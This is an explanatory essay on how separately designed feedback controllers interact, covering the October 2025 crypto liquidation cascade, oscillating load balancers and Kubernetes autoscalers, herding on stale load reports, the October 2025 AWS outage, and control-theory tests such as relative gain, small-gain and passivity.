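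On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports, and Bitcoin fell from $122,574 to $104,783, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. Exchanges liquidated about $19 billion of positions in at least 1.6 million accounts. The main cause is still in dispute, according to a law firm's note, SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*. The journalist Molly White considered borrowed money the biggest factor and described the result as a feedback loop.

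*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) measures the loop using data from the exchange Hyperliquid, which publishes every trade and identifies the forced ones. The gain is again a product of two factors, how far the price falls for each dollar of forced selling and how many dollars of positions a given fall liquidates. Suppose $100 million of forced sales lowers the price by 0.2%, and each 1% fall liquidates another $100 million. The first sales then force $20 million more, those force $4 million, and so on, for a total of $125 million. The gain is 0.2, and the total is the initial selling divided by (1 − 0.2).

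Garcia Seuma's estimate for the October crash stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. At that level, liquidations triggered by other liquidations added only about 11 to 25% to the forced selling caused by the original shock. The rounds died out, so the feedback amplified the shock but did not run away. The cascade was still very fast, and 88% of the forced selling that followed the steepest hour of the fall took place within 30 minutes.

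Hyperliquid's backstop, which takes over failing positions without selling them on the open market, kept the gain low by absorbing 63% of the forced selling. An exchange with a weaker backstop could have had a higher gain. Forced sales on one exchange can also lower prices on others, and a measurement made inside Hyperliquid misses any liquidations they cause there.

Garcia Seuma compared seven crypto crashes between 2022 and 2025 with similar price falls that had not turned into cascades. If gain alone determined how bad a crash became, it should have risen towards 1 beforehand, but the estimated gain was above the median of the comparison cases in only four of the seven. He concludes that severity depends on the size of the shock, the positions in the price's path and how many other traders withdraw. A later fall fits this conclusion. Bitcoin dropped about 14% in a day in early December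 2026, much as it had in October 2025, but exchanges liquidated only $3.74 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Crypto Exchanges Liquidate $3.74 Billion in Fifth-Largest Event on Record* (2026).

When a backstop is not enough, exchanges turn to auto-deleveraging, in which a program closes some customers' profitable positions to cover other customers' losses. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way on 10 October, mostly within five minutes. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) cites reports that Binance and other large exchanges did the same. This breaks the loop because the exchange no longer has to find buyers for the losing positions in a falling market. But customers who held the profitable positions to offset losses elsewhere lose that protection during the crash and may have to sell something else.

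## Autoscalers, load balancers and power managers that oscillate

Controllers in data centres also act on shared quantities, mainly each server's workload. A website's owner typically rents servers and runs a load balancer, a program that decides which server handles each request. The company that owns the servers runs its own controllers, such as a power manager, which slows down idle processors to save electricity. Neither side can see the other's controllers. Ford's 2012 thought experiment pairs a load balancer with a power manager.

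### Two controllers that act once a minute

In Ford's example, a customer rents two virtual servers. Once a minute, the customer's load balancer compares their response times over the past minute and shifts traffic towards the less loaded one. The provider's power manager also acts once a minute, speeding up a processor that was busy over the past minute and slowing down one that was idle. If server 1 is slightly overloaded, either response alone would correct the problem. Together, they give server 1 less traffic and a faster processor, which leaves it more underloaded than it had been overloaded. Both controllers then make larger changes in the opposite direction. Eventually all the traffic swings back and forth between the servers, leaving half the capacity idle.

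Two controllers that each correct 1.2 times the measured error (k = 1.2) multiply that error by −1.4 when they act together, so the load swings back and forth by a growing amount. If server 1 starts with 51% of the load, one percentage point too much, then after 12 minutes a single server receives all the traffic. If only the timing changes, so that the controllers take turns and each uses a fresh measurement, 4% of the imbalance remains after both have acted.

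Ford's controllers work from the average over the past minute, however, and this average still includes the time before the other controller's last correction. That makes taking turns less effective. If one controller acts a fraction φ of a minute after the other, the size of the larger solution z of

z² + (1.4 − c)z + c = 0, where c = 1.44φ(1 − φ),

gives the growth of the imbalance per minute. At φ = 0 the larger solution is −1.4, as before. At φ = 1/2, when the controllers act half a minute apart, the swings shrink by 40% a minute. The boundary is at φ = 1/6, so the swings grow if the controllers act within 10 seconds of each other and die out otherwise.

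Ford points out that the two clocks probably run at slightly different rates, so the controllers will eventually synchronize. If one clock gains a tenth of a second a minute, the pair takes 200 minutes to drift through the unstable range of timings and is then stable for 400. An engineer who tested the combination for an afternoon could easily miss the problem.

The gains of 1.2 are an assumption, and two controllers with k = 0.9 would settle regardless of their timing. Ford called the example "perhaps contrived" and thought engineers might quickly find and fix such a fault. Cases published since then mostly involve other pairs of controllers.

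*Cloud Application Predictability through Integrated Load-Balancing and Service Time Control* (Nylander, Thelander Andrén and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation of a load balancer in front of five identical servers. Each server had its own controller, which left out the optional part of a response when responses became too slow, so that 95% of full responses would arrive within a second. The balancer sent each request to the server with the shortest queue, which is usually one of the best rules. But response times varied more than when it chose servers at random, especially after traffic jumped from 400 to 1,500 requests a second.

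Nylander and colleagues blame the delay between the balancer's choice of server and the server's decision about what to leave out. The balancer chooses when a request arrives, but the server decides only after the request has waited in its queue, and the wait gets longer as traffic rises. A balancer that chooses at random doesn't react to the queues, so it cannot work against the servers' controllers.

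A balancer that compares response times, as Ford's does, also has trouble judging how busy such servers are, because a server that drops optional work to keep its response time on target looks equally fast at almost any load. *Control Strategies for Improving Cloud Service Robustness* (Dürango, 2016) presents balancers that allow for this, and in simulations they gave more users full responses than existing balancers did. Nylander and colleagues instead keep all requests in one queue at the balancer and decide about optional content when a request leaves it, which removes the delay. Both remedies require one designer for the balancer and the servers, but in Ford's example they have separate designers.

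### How an autoscaler decides

An autoscaler is a program that adds and removes servers, or copies of an application, as demand changes. A widely used one comes with Kubernetes, free software that runs applications on groups of machines. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives its rule, which the program applies every 15 seconds:

desired copies = current copies × (measured value ÷ target value), rounded up.

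In an example from Kubernetes (2025), 50 copies of a web application use 90% of their processor allowance, and the target is 75%. The rule gives 50 × 90 ÷ 75 = 60 copies. If demand stays the same, 60 copies will run at 75%.

The rule is therefore designed to remove the whole error in one step, so k = 1. This is safe with fresh measurements, where the limit is 2. With measurements one round old, the limit is 1, which k equals. Suppose demand is constant but every reading is 15 seconds late. After the scaler goes from 50 copies to 60, it still uses the old reading of 90% and goes to 72. It stays there for a round because the reading of 75% from the 60 copies has just arrived. It then uses the reading of 62.5% from the 72 copies twice, going to 60 and then to 50. After one more round at 50, the 90-second cycle repeats.

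Kubernetes has several safeguards against this. When it scales on processor use, it assumes that copies still starting up use 0%. In the example, 50 copies at 90% and 10 at 0% average 75%, so the scaler doesn't increase the count to 72. This compensates for the delay in starting new copies, but not for other delays, such as slow collection of measurements.

The scaler also does nothing when the measured value is within 10% of the target. With a target of 75%, it ignores any reading between 67.5% and 82.5%. This tolerance stops small fluctuations from changing the number of copies, but a service with 1,000 copies could be running up to 100 too many without the scaler reacting. Since version 1.33, users have been able to set the tolerance separately for each application.

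The last safeguard is a waiting window for removals only. By default the scaler goes down only to the highest number it has calculated in the past five minutes. Increases need no wait, and the number of copies can double every 15 seconds. If the late readings in the example still pushed the scaler up to 72 copies, it would stay there for five minutes and then go down to 60. It would calculate 50 from the next late reading, but 60 would still be the highest number in the window, so it would stay at 60. The scaler would overshoot once and run 12 unnecessary copies for five minutes, instead of cycling endlessly.

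Renting a new virtual machine can take much longer than starting a copy of an application. Dürango's thesis includes an autoscaler that accounts for machines it has ordered that have not started yet. In simulations, it brought response times under control faster than a scaler that only reacted to thresholds.

### Several scalers for one application

An application on Kubernetes can have several scalers at once. Kubernetes' *Autoscaling Workloads* lists the horizontal scaler, which changes the number of copies, and a vertical scaler, which changes how much processor and memory each copy reserves. An event-driven scaler reacts to events such as messages waiting in a queue, and a node scaler adds and removes machines. The vertical and event-driven scalers are separate projects that administrators install themselves. *An SLO Driven and Cost-Aware Autoscaling Framework for Kubernetes* (Punniyamoorthy,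 Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the horizontal, vertical and node scalers as "largely independent control loops".

Kubernetes autoscalers work at different speeds. By default in Gardener, a project for managing Kubernetes clusters, the horizontal scaler recalculates every 15 seconds and the vertical one every minute. The node scaler removes a machine only after 30 minutes of low use, and not within an hour of adding one. Control engineers call this timescale separation, which means making one controller so slow that a faster one can treat it as constant. It keeps the scalers from counteracting each other over short fluctuations. In a sudden surge, however, the horizontal scaler can create copies faster than the node scaler can provide machines, leaving the extra copies with nowhere to run.

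The horizontal and vertical scalers can also drive each other in one direction. Gardener describes this loop, and the default settings show how strong it can be. The horizontal scaler usually measures utilisation, which is a copy's usage divided by its reservation. The vertical scaler sets the reservation to cover 90% of past usage readings, plus a 15% margin. If usage is steady, utilisation ends up at 100 ÷ 115, or about 87%.

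With a target of 75%, the horizontal scaler responds to 87% utilisation by increasing the number of copies by 16%. Each copy then does less work, so the vertical scaler reduces the reservations to match, and utilisation returns to 87%. Each trip around this loop adds another 16%, so the number of copies doubles about every five trips although demand has not changed. The growth stops when the application reaches its maximum number of copies or the smallest reservation allowed. It would probably be slow, because the vertical scaler bases its reservations on a long history of usage. With a target of 80%, 87% utilisation is within the horizontal scaler's 10% tolerance, so it adds no copies.

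Gardener's remedy is to have the horizontal scaler measure absolute usage, such as two processors per copy, instead of a percentage of the reservation. The vertical scaler's changes then don't affect what the horizontal scaler measures. The horizontal scaler still affects the vertical one, but an effect in only one direction cannot form a loop. The *Known limitations* section of the vertical scaler's documentation and Microsoft both advise against running the two scalers on the same processor or memory measurements. These warnings suggest engineers take the problem seriously, but they don't show how often it occurs.

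Punniyamoorthy and colleagues tested a supervisory program that coordinates the scalers. It watches response times and queues as well as processor use, and it checks whether there are enough machines before adding copies. Response times missed their targets for a total of 1,280 seconds with the default horizontal scaler, 980 seconds with a hand-tuned one, and 870 seconds with the new program. Tuning a single scaler therefore achieved most of the improvement. The new program also differed from the others in several ways, so the rest may not come from coordination.

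Autoscalers also make it harder to predict what a change to the system will do. *Top-Level Operational Equilibrium* (Casamayor Pujol, Rouska and Sedlak, 2026) examines when an operator can predict this from records of normal operation, without experimenting. In the paper's simplest models, chains of servers without an autoscaler, the prediction for a change in load is exact. In a model of a queue whose autoscaler uses different thresholds for adding and removing servers, the predictions were wrong by at least 41% of the true long-run effect, and by 190% when the autoscaler reacted about as fast as the queue settled. These are mathematical models, and nobody has yet tested the method on records from a real service.

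### When even balancing hides the signal

Scalers depend on load balancers even when nothing oscillates. *Slant* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that a balancer that spreads requests evenly typically leaves every copy of an application 50 to 60% busy. A vertical scaler then leaves the reservations unchanged, because increasing them isn't clearly necessary and cutting them isn't safe. The spare capacity that each copy keeps for bursts adds up across all the copies.

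Their load balancer, also called Slant, spreads requests unevenly on purpose. It keeps some copies busy and others nearly idle, so that the vertical scaler can raise the reservations of the busy copies early and safely cut those of the idle ones. Slant first measures how busy a service can get before it slows down sharply, a limit that ranged from 60 to 85% in the services tested. It recalculates the split every five seconds rather than with every request, partly to avoid causing oscillations itself.

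Zhang and colleagues tested Slant on a model social network made up of 28 small services. The first three rows of the table show tests in which the load suddenly doubled, and the last two show tests in which it stayed at 60% of the maximum.

| Measure | Even spread | Slant |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the scaler first added capacity | 33 s | 18 s |
| Time until capacity reached the required level | 78 s | 52 s |
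| Share of requests that were too slow while scaling up | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Processor cores reserved | 115.0 | 81.5 |
| Time within which 99% of responses arrived | 156 ms | 128 ms |

Nearly all the saving in cores came from the uneven split. With an even split and everything else unchanged, the system reserved 110 cores. The saving was smaller in a simpler application, an online shop with 10 services, where Slant cut the number of cores from 48.5 to 43.5.

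Slant creates another feedback loop, because the scaler's changes alter the measurements Slant uses to direct traffic. Zhang and colleagues included a fallback that returns to spreading traffic evenly when several copies have problems. Under constant load, 0.02% of requests were too slow with the fallback and 0.18% without it.

The Kubernetes horizontal scaler uses the average over all copies, so uneven spreading would not give it a clearer signal. Two copies at 90% and 10% have the same average as two at 50%. Uneven spreading can therefore overload one copy while the average looks fine, and Gardener advises particular care with load balancing for this reason. An application that uses both scalers may need its balancer to do two different things.

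### Herds of requests

A large service needs many load balancers, and each needs data on how busy the servers are. Querying every server before every request would add a lot of overhead, so the balancers might instead use a saved report and refresh it at intervals. The engineer Marc Brooker warned against this on Marc's Blog (2012) because, until the next report, every balancer sends its requests to the servers that were least busy in the last one, and those servers become the busiest.

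Mitzenmacher (2000), in *How useful is old information?*, mathematically analysed load balancing in which jobs arrive at random and are assigned to servers using out-of-date queue lengths. In one version of the model, a board shows the queue lengths and is updated at fixed intervals. In the limit of very many servers, the system settles into a fixed cycle that repeats with every update.

A simplified version with 100 servers, 90% busy, illustrates such a cycle. The average job takes one unit of time, so 90 jobs arrive in each unit, and the board updates every 10 units. All 900 jobs that arrive between updates go to the servers that the board lists as idle. If there are 20 of these, each receives 45 jobs and has 35 left at the next update. It receives no more work until it has cleared them, which takes another 35 units, and it then stands idle for 5 units until the board lists it again. The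 servers therefore form five groups of 20 that are overloaded in turn. Each server works for 45 of every 50 units, which matches the 90% load.

Jobs that follow the reports in this cycle spend an average of about 18 time units in the system, compared with 10 if every job chose a server at random. The wait is roughly proportional to the age of the reports, so following them would beat choosing at random if they were updated every time unit.

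Mitzenmacher found that a small amount of randomness largely solves the problem. Each job picks two servers at random and goes to the one with the shorter reported queue. With 100 servers, any given server is one of the two picks for only 2% of jobs, so it receives at most 1.8 jobs per unit, however short its reported queue, compared with 4.5 in the herd. Between updates its queue grows by at most about 8 jobs on average, compared with 35. Choosing between two servers caps the loop gain because it limits how much a report can shift traffic. When the reports are up to date, the standard formula gives an average of 2.6 units per job, so the rule also does far better than purely random assignment.

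Another solution is for the balancers to use different information. *LSQ*, by Vargaftik, Keslassy and Orda, has each balancer keep its own record of the queues. The records may all be out of date, but in different ways, so the balancers don't all send their requests to the same servers.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The outage in Amazon's cloud was a similar failure in a working system. According to AWS, it began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, when a major database service lost its network address. Engineers had restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but by then the systems that start new servers had fallen behind. New servers were starting again by 5:28, but they received their network settings late because the program that distributes those settings also had a backlog.

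The late settings made AWS's health checks alternate between pass and fail, so healthy machines were repeatedly removed from the public address list and added back. The alternating results slowed the checks and triggered automatic failover, which withdraws a load balancer's capacity in a whole group of data centres. Where the remaining machines could not handle the traffic, customers' connections failed.

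AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought all the healthy machines back into service and ended the extra connection errors. They left it off until 2:09 p.m., shortly after the systems for starting servers had fully recovered.

Other automatic systems also reacted to the false alarms. From 7:04 a.m., they shut down servers behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, because the servers had failed health checks. New servers would normally have replaced them, but AWS was still limiting launches while it recovered from the earlier failure. Parts of Lambda were short of servers until 11:27. Shutting down unhealthy servers and limiting launches during a recovery are both reasonable rules, but together they shrank a group of working servers.

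AWS documents that alternating checks overloaded the system and led to failovers, but it doesn't say whether the overload made more checks alternate, so it is unclear whether this was a runaway feedback loop. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed checks cause a failover. This would cap the damage but not stop the checks from alternating.

A race between two copies of an address-updating program started the outage, not a feedback loop. Each copy checked only once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the one in force. One copy was unusually slow that night, and its check was out of date by the time it reached the database service's address, so it overwrote a newer plan with its old one. The other copy then deleted the old plan, which left the address empty and blocked further updates until engineers repaired it by hand.

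Old information contributed to this failure, as it does in herding. But neither copy was measuring a quantity and correcting it, and the error happened once and did not grow from round to round, so weaker corrections would not have prevented it. A race like this needs a different remedy, such as checking a plan's age at the moment of applying it. AWS switched off the database service's address-updating system worldwide until it could fix the race and add protection against applying incorrect plans.

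## Control theory's tests for separately designed loops

A general theorem supports Gardener's remedy for the two scalers. If loop A disturbs loop B but B never disturbs A, the joined system is stable exactly when each loop is stable alone, however strong the disturbance. The difficult cases are those in which each loop disturbs the other. Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005) prove the theorem in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, a textbook that covers what they call independent design, in which engineers tune each controller on its own loop with little regard for the others. According to *Interaction*, a chapter from another control textbook, a large plant can have thousands of loops, and engineers can often tune them one by one because the loops barely affect each other.

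### When a neighbour reverses a controller's effect

Suppose two heaters warm two adjoining rooms, and a separate controller runs each heater. One unit of heat warms the heater's own room by 1 degree and the other room by 0.8:

y₁ = u₁ + 0.8u₂

y₂ = 0.8u₁ + u₂

Here u is the heat and y the temperature, both measured from their normal levels. While controller 2 is off, each extra unit of heat from heater 1 warms room 1 by 1 degree. If controller 2 is on and keeps room 2 exactly at its target, it offsets the 0.8 degrees that heater 1 adds there by cutting heater 2's output by 0.8 units, which cools room 1 by 0.64 degrees. Each extra unit from heater 1 then warms room 1 by only 0.36 degrees.

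Raising the cross effects to 1.2, as might happen if somebody had mixed up the sensors, reverses heater 1's net effect on its own room. One unit from heater 1 warms room 2 by 1.2 degrees, so controller 2 cuts its heat by 1.2 units, which cools room 1 by 1.44 degrees. Heater 1 warms room 1 directly by only 1 degree, so the net effect is −0.44 degrees. When room 1 is too warm, controller 1 turns its heater down, and the room gets warmer.

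In 1966 Bristol proposed a measure for this, the relative gain. It is the effect of an actuator on its own measurement with the other controllers off, divided by the same effect with the others on and holding their goals perfectly. For two loops,

relative gain = 1 ÷ (1 − product of the cross effects ÷ product of the direct effects).

The two pairs of heaters have relative gains of 1 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 2.8 and 1 ÷ −0.44 ≈ −2.3. A relative gain of 1 means that the other loop does not change a loop's strength. The other loop weakens it if the value is above 1, strengthens it if the value is between 0 and 1, and reverses it if the value is below 0.

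The one-line model from the start shows what reversal does when both controllers run. Each round, each controller changes its heat by k times its own room's deviation, in the opposite direction. Any pair of deviations combines a shared part, where both rooms are too warm by the same amount, and an opposed part, where one is too warm and the other equally too cold. With cross effects c, each round multiplies the shared part by 1 − k(1 + c) and the opposed part by 1 − k(1 − c). For k = 0.5 and c = 0.8, these factors are 0.1 and 0.9, so the rooms settle, but an opposed deviation takes six or seven rounds to halve because the controllers work against each other. For c = 1.2, the factors are −0.1 and 1.1, so an opposed deviation grows by 10% a round. Reducing k stops overcorrection, but it only slows this growth.

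An engineer who tunes controller 1 on the running system will notice that it pushes the wrong way and may reverse it. With k₁ = −0.5 and k₂ = 1, deviations in both rooms then die out as long as controller 2 keeps responding. But if someone switches controller 2 off for maintenance, heater 1 regains its ordinary effect, and the reversed controller multiplies its room's deviation by 1.5 every round. The same happens if heater 2 reaches its maximum, because controller 2 can't increase the heat any further and so stops responding.

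Skogestad and Postlethwaite give a theorem for systems that are stable without control and in which every controller has integral action, meaning that it keeps adjusting as long as any error remains. If one of the loops has a negative relative gain for lasting changes, then at least one of three things is true however the controllers are tuned: the whole system is unstable with every loop running, that loop is unstable on its own, or the system becomes unstable when that loop goes out of service.

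For two loops, if the relative gain is positive, some pair of settings stays stable however far anyone turns down either controller. A particular pair may lack this property. With cross effects of 0.8, for example, the relative gain is positive, but setting k = 1.2 in both rooms multiplies the shared part by −1.16 each round, so it grows without limit.

A loop with a positive relative gain can still become unstable if the other controller drops out. An engineer who tunes controller 1 while controller 2 is running measures the weakened effect of 0.36 and might choose k = 2.5, which removes 90% of a deviation each round. If controller 2 then drops out, the same setting multiplies the deviation by −1.5 each round, so the deviation grows.

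In the worked example in *Interaction*, the tuning of controller 2 can reverse the sign of actuator 1's lasting effect on its own measurement. Controller 2 responds to its error in proportion to a setting k₂, and the effect is (1 − k₂)/(1 + k₂). When k₂ is 0, the effect is 1 and loop 1 behaves well. At 0.8 the effect is 0.11 and loop 1 is sluggish. At 1.6 it is −0.23 and loop 1 is unstable, even though controller 1 hasn't changed. (The chapter's text gives 0.8 as the unstable setting, but by its own formula the sign changes at 1.) Swapping the two actuators between the controllers largely fixes this, and the effect then stays between 1 and 2 for every k₂. Bristol advised matching actuators to measurements so that the relative gains are positive and close to 1. When different firms own the actuators, nobody is in a position to do this matching.

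Very large relative gains are also a warning. For a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling, Skogestad and Postlethwaite calculate a relative gain of 35. Changing only one of the column's four effects by 1/35, or about 3%, would bring the weakened effect to zero, and a larger change would reverse it. The four effects tend to change together in a real column, so Skogestad and Postlethwaite consider this error less worrying than errors in the actuators.

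The relative gain can also depend on how fast things change. One example is a large pressurised vessel in which one valve controls the liquid level and another the pressure. The relative gain of the obvious arrangement is 1 for very slow and very fast changes, but only about 0.25 for swings that take about ten minutes, so each loop then makes the other four times as strong. A test based on lasting effects would show no interaction.

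### Frequency response and the small-gain theorem

Engineers describe this dependence on speed with the frequency response. They feed a part of the system a steady swing at a fixed rate and compare it with the swing that comes out. The output swing's size divided by the input swing's size is the part's gain at that rate, and the shift in timing is its phase. They repeat this for swings ranging from very slow to very fast. A room that takes about ten minutes to follow its heater passes on almost all of a swing that lasts a day, but only about 16% of one that lasts ten minutes. A pure delay passes on swings of every rate at full size and only shifts them in time.

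In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, Zames (1966) proved what is now called the small-gain theorem. A loop of stable parts is itself stable if the product of the parts' largest gains, each taken over all frequencies, is below 1. Stable here means that limited disturbances cause only limited deviations. As in the liquidation cascade, a loop with gain g can enlarge a disturbance to at most 1/(1 − g) times its size.

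The argument uses only the sizes of the effects, so the theorem holds for any delay and whether the effects push up or down. Zames did not even require the parts to be linear or to behave the same way over time, so the theorem suits parts designed separately. However, it fails to confirm the stability of many loops that work. The output of a controller with integral action keeps growing as long as a small error persists, so its gain has no upper limit as swings get slower. Applied directly, the theorem cannot show that even a loop with a single controller at k = 0.5 is stable.

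Engineers apply the small-gain test to the path between the loops, not the path within each. Suppose a swinging disturbance of size 1 reaches room 1. Controller 1 changes its heat by r₁, which depends on how fast the disturbance swings. This disturbs room 2 by 0.8r₁, controller 2 responds with 0.8r₁r₂, and room 1 receives 0.64r₁r₂ back. That returning disturbance is below 1 at every swing rate if r₁ and r₂ both stay below 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

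A lasting disturbance always gives r = 1, because each controller fully cancels it. If k is above 1, the largest response is k/(2 − k), which occurs when the disturbance changes sign every round.

| k of each controller | Largest response | Gain of a trip through both loops | Slowest-fading deviation changes per round by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 | × 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.64 | × 0.8 |
| 1.1 | 1.22 | 0.96 | × 0.98 |
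| 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.44 | × 1.16 (grows) |

The test is exact here, since it gives the same limit as the direct calculation, k = 1.11. Each controller's designer needs to know only the number 1.25, not the other controller's k. With cross effects of 1.2, the allowance falls to 0.83, which no controller that fully cancels lasting disturbances can meet.

The test becomes too strict when there are more controllers. If twenty controllers each disturb each of the others with a cross effect of 0.1, the disturbances reaching each one add up to 1.9. The allowed response is then 1 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 0.53, which again rules out any controller with integral action. Yet with k = 0.5 each, all twenty settle, and every deviation shrinks by at least 45% a round. The test is too strict here because it allows for disturbances arriving with the worst possible timing, which doesn't happen in this system.

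Tests that rely on frequency response also assume that parts are linear, so that doubling the input doubles the output, but a valve that is fully open is no longer linear. To test how much this matters, Territo, Briceno-Mena and Romagnoli (2026) simulated a chemical plant with several designs for reusing its heat in *A Plantwide Simulation Library for Control-Oriented Design*. They calculated a linear damping ratio for each design, which is zero if some swing never dies out. All the designs were stable by this measure, but the one that recovered the most heat had a ratio of only 0.013, compared with about 0.155 for the others. When production rose by 10%, that design went into a limit cycle in which the reactor's temperature swung between 356 and 372 kelvin every 23 minutes and the cooling valve was at one of its limits three quarters of the time.

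The linear measure ranked the designs correctly but was much worse at identifying which of 2,016 simulated runs would cycle. Eighty-two did, and a threshold loose enough to catch 60 of them raised 173 false alarms. A program trained on the first 100 minutes after each upset caught 60 with 5 false alarms. These results come from a single simulated plant, but the reason for the difference is general. The size of the cycle depended on the valve's limits, which a linear calculation leaves out.

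### Parts that never give out more energy than they took in

Passivity mainly limits the timing of a part's response, whereas small gain limits only its size. A part is passive if, over any period, it gives out no more energy than it has received plus whatever it stored at the start. Resistors, capacitors and coils are all passive, since a resistor only turns energy into heat and a capacitor or coil only returns energy it has stored. The idea comes from circuit theory, and Willems turned it into a general theory in the 1970s, according to Huang, Häberle and colleagues (2026) in *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems*. In that theory, the stored quantity can be anything that never goes below zero and never rises faster than the part's input multiplied by its output, even if it isn't physical energy.

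For example, one maker might supply a controller that resists a cart's motion along a track with a force of k times its speed, and another might attach a spring. The cart and spring exchange energy without creating any, while the controller removes it at a rate of k × speed². Their total energy can only fall, so the cart comes to rest. This holds for any positive k, any stiffness and any number of further springs and dampers, whereas in the one-line model the controllers' k's had to add up to less than 2.

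Two passive parts can swing forever when connected, as a frictionless cart on a spring does, so at least one part has to lose energy at every rate of swing. The precise condition, as stated in *Decentralized Stability Certificates in IBR-Dominated Grids* (Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), is that one part must be passive, the other must be strictly passive, and the product of their gains for infinitely fast swings must be below 1. Zames proved an earlier version of this in the same paper as the small-gain theorem.

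Passivity is attractive for equipment from different makers because each maker can test a part alone, without knowing what it will be connected to. Lecture slides from KTH (2010), a technical university in Stockholm, give the main theorem, that connecting passive systems in a feedback loop produces another passive system. A third maker can therefore add a passive part later without anyone repeating the analysis. Work on electricity grids has begun to turn this into a local certificate, a test on one device alone that protects the whole system if every device passes.

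Delay destroys passivity because a passive part with one input and one output never shifts a swing by more than a quarter of a cycle, while a fixed delay exceeds that limit when the swing is fast enough. If the cart swings on its spring once a second and the controller's speed reading is half a second old, the controller pushes in the direction the cart is already moving and adds energy. Even a very weak controller makes the swing grow if the delay is between a quarter and three quarters of a cycle. Without the spring, a cart of mass 1 settles only if k times the delay is below π/2, so the controller is safe only if it is weak enough.

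Measuring at intervals also removes the guarantee of stability. If the controller reads the speed once a round and holds its push constant until the next reading, each round multiplies the speed by 1 − kT, where T is the length of the round. As in the one-line model, the swings in speed grow if kT exceeds 2. A controller that responded continuously and instantly would have no such limit.

MathWorks, which makes engineering software, demonstrates the problem on a passive controller for a flexible beam. The loop is stable without delays but becomes unstable when readings take 1 unit of time to arrive and commands take 2. MathWorks fixes this with the scattering transformation, which changes the signals sent over the network but not the controller. Each end sends a combination of its input and output, chosen to make the delayed connection passive. Both ends must apply the same transformation,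 so their makers need to agree on one.

Passivity is hard to achieve in real equipment. Huang and colleagues note that power converters have trouble meeting either the passivity or the small-gain condition at every frequency, and much of their review covers newer tests that combine information about size and timing. Passivity also requires an input and an output whose product measures a supply of energy, such as force and speed or voltage and current. This makes it hard to apply to a repricing bot, which reads one price and sets another and has no obvious equivalent of energy.

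### Making one loop much slower

Kubernetes autoscalers use timescale separation, which Skogestad and Postlethwaite say requires response times that differ by a factor of about five. The fast loop then finishes before the slow loop acts again, so the fast loop's exact settings hardly matter.

Two controllers with k = 1.2 acting on the same quantity multiply its deviation by −1.4 each round, so the deviation grows. If one of them acts only every second round, two rounds multiply the deviation by −1.4 × −0.2 = 0.28 and it dies out, so a twofold difference in how often they act is enough in this case.

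In other cases, a factor of five is too small. Skogestad and Postlethwaite analyse two loops in which actuator 1 moves its own measurement by 1 and the other measurement by 5, while actuator 2 moves its own by 1 and the other by −1. They design loop 1 to respond five times more slowly than loop 2, yet the system swings badly before it settles. The relative gain is 1 ÷ (1 + 5) = 0.17, so once loop 2 is running, actuator 1 affects its own measurement six times as strongly as its designer assumed. Loop 1's effective response time is then 5/6 of loop 2's, so the two are no longer separated. The swings disappeared only when they designed loop 1 to be about 22 times slower, which made it 3.7 times slower in practice. The factor of five is therefore safer when applied to response times measured with the other loop running.

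Interaction between loops can cause errors without making them unstable. If actuator 2 has no effect on measurement 1, the pair is stable at any speeds. When both loops are equally fast, though, a change of 1 in the goal of loop 1 can push measurement 2 about 2.5 away from its own goal. Making loop 1 five times slower reduces this error to below 1. In a line of stable loops where each affects only the next, a disturbance can grow at every step, as it does in a line of cars following each other.

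Running the loops at different speeds does not correct a reversed sign. When the cross effects are 1.2, controller 2 has already settled each time a slow controller 1 acts, and controller 1's effect is then −0.44. Slowing controller 1 further only slows the growth. The different speeds of the horizontal and vertical autoscalers likewise slow the growth in copies but do not stop it.

### What local controllers cannot reach

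Some instabilities cannot be fixed by any choice of settings. Skogestad and Postlethwaite describe a case that comes close, using their own offices, one in Britain and the other in Norway. Each man's controller reads the temperature in the other's office and adjusts the heating in his own. Neither controller can work alone, because its heater does not affect the temperature it reads. Together they form a single loop, since each heater affects the temperature the other controller reads. The pair can hold both temperatures, though badly, if someone tunes them together and reverses the sign of one.

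If the Norwegian heater breaks, the Norwegian controller can still read the British temperature but can no longer act on anything. The British controller can heat the British office but can read only the Norwegian temperature, which gives no information about the British one. A single system could solve the problem by passing the British reading to the British controller, but two local controllers cannot solve it, whatever their settings.

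A decentralised fixed mode is a pattern of behaviour that no set of local controllers can change. The usual definition covers controllers whose rules are linear and do not change over time. A fixed mode is harmless if it fades without correction, as when an office drifts towards the outdoor temperature. If it grows without correction, as could happen in some chemical reactors, it would be a runaway that no retuning could stop. Engineers who have a full model can look for fixed modes by choosing random settings for all the local controllers, calculating how fast each pattern grows or fades, and repeating this with new settings. The rates that stay the same every time belong to fixed modes. To remove a fixed mode, engineers have to add a connection, such as a shared measurement or another actuator.

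### How far each test gets without an architect

Ford pointed out that most control theory assumes an architect who knows every loop. He suggested starting from research on internet routing, where the policies of independently run networks are known to cause flapping, but added that most remedies from that research work only for routing. His objection to control theory applies to power grids as well as clouds. Huang and colleagues write that complete models of grids with many converters are unavailable because operators and vendors keep their data separate.

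Calculating the relative gain does not require anyone to reveal a controller's program, but it does require knowing every direct and cross effect in the shared system. A firm can measure the effect of its own actions while its neighbours' controllers are running, but the ratio also requires the same measurement with those controllers off. A neighbour's outage may be the firm's only chance to take it. If the effect has the opposite sign with those controllers off, the firm's own controller will fail during the same outage.

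Under the small-gain theorem, each party only has to keep its response below a published limit. Someone must still measure the cross effects and set that limit, which shrinks as more parties join. This is a smaller job than the architect's, closer to that of a regulator who divides a limited total among the parties.

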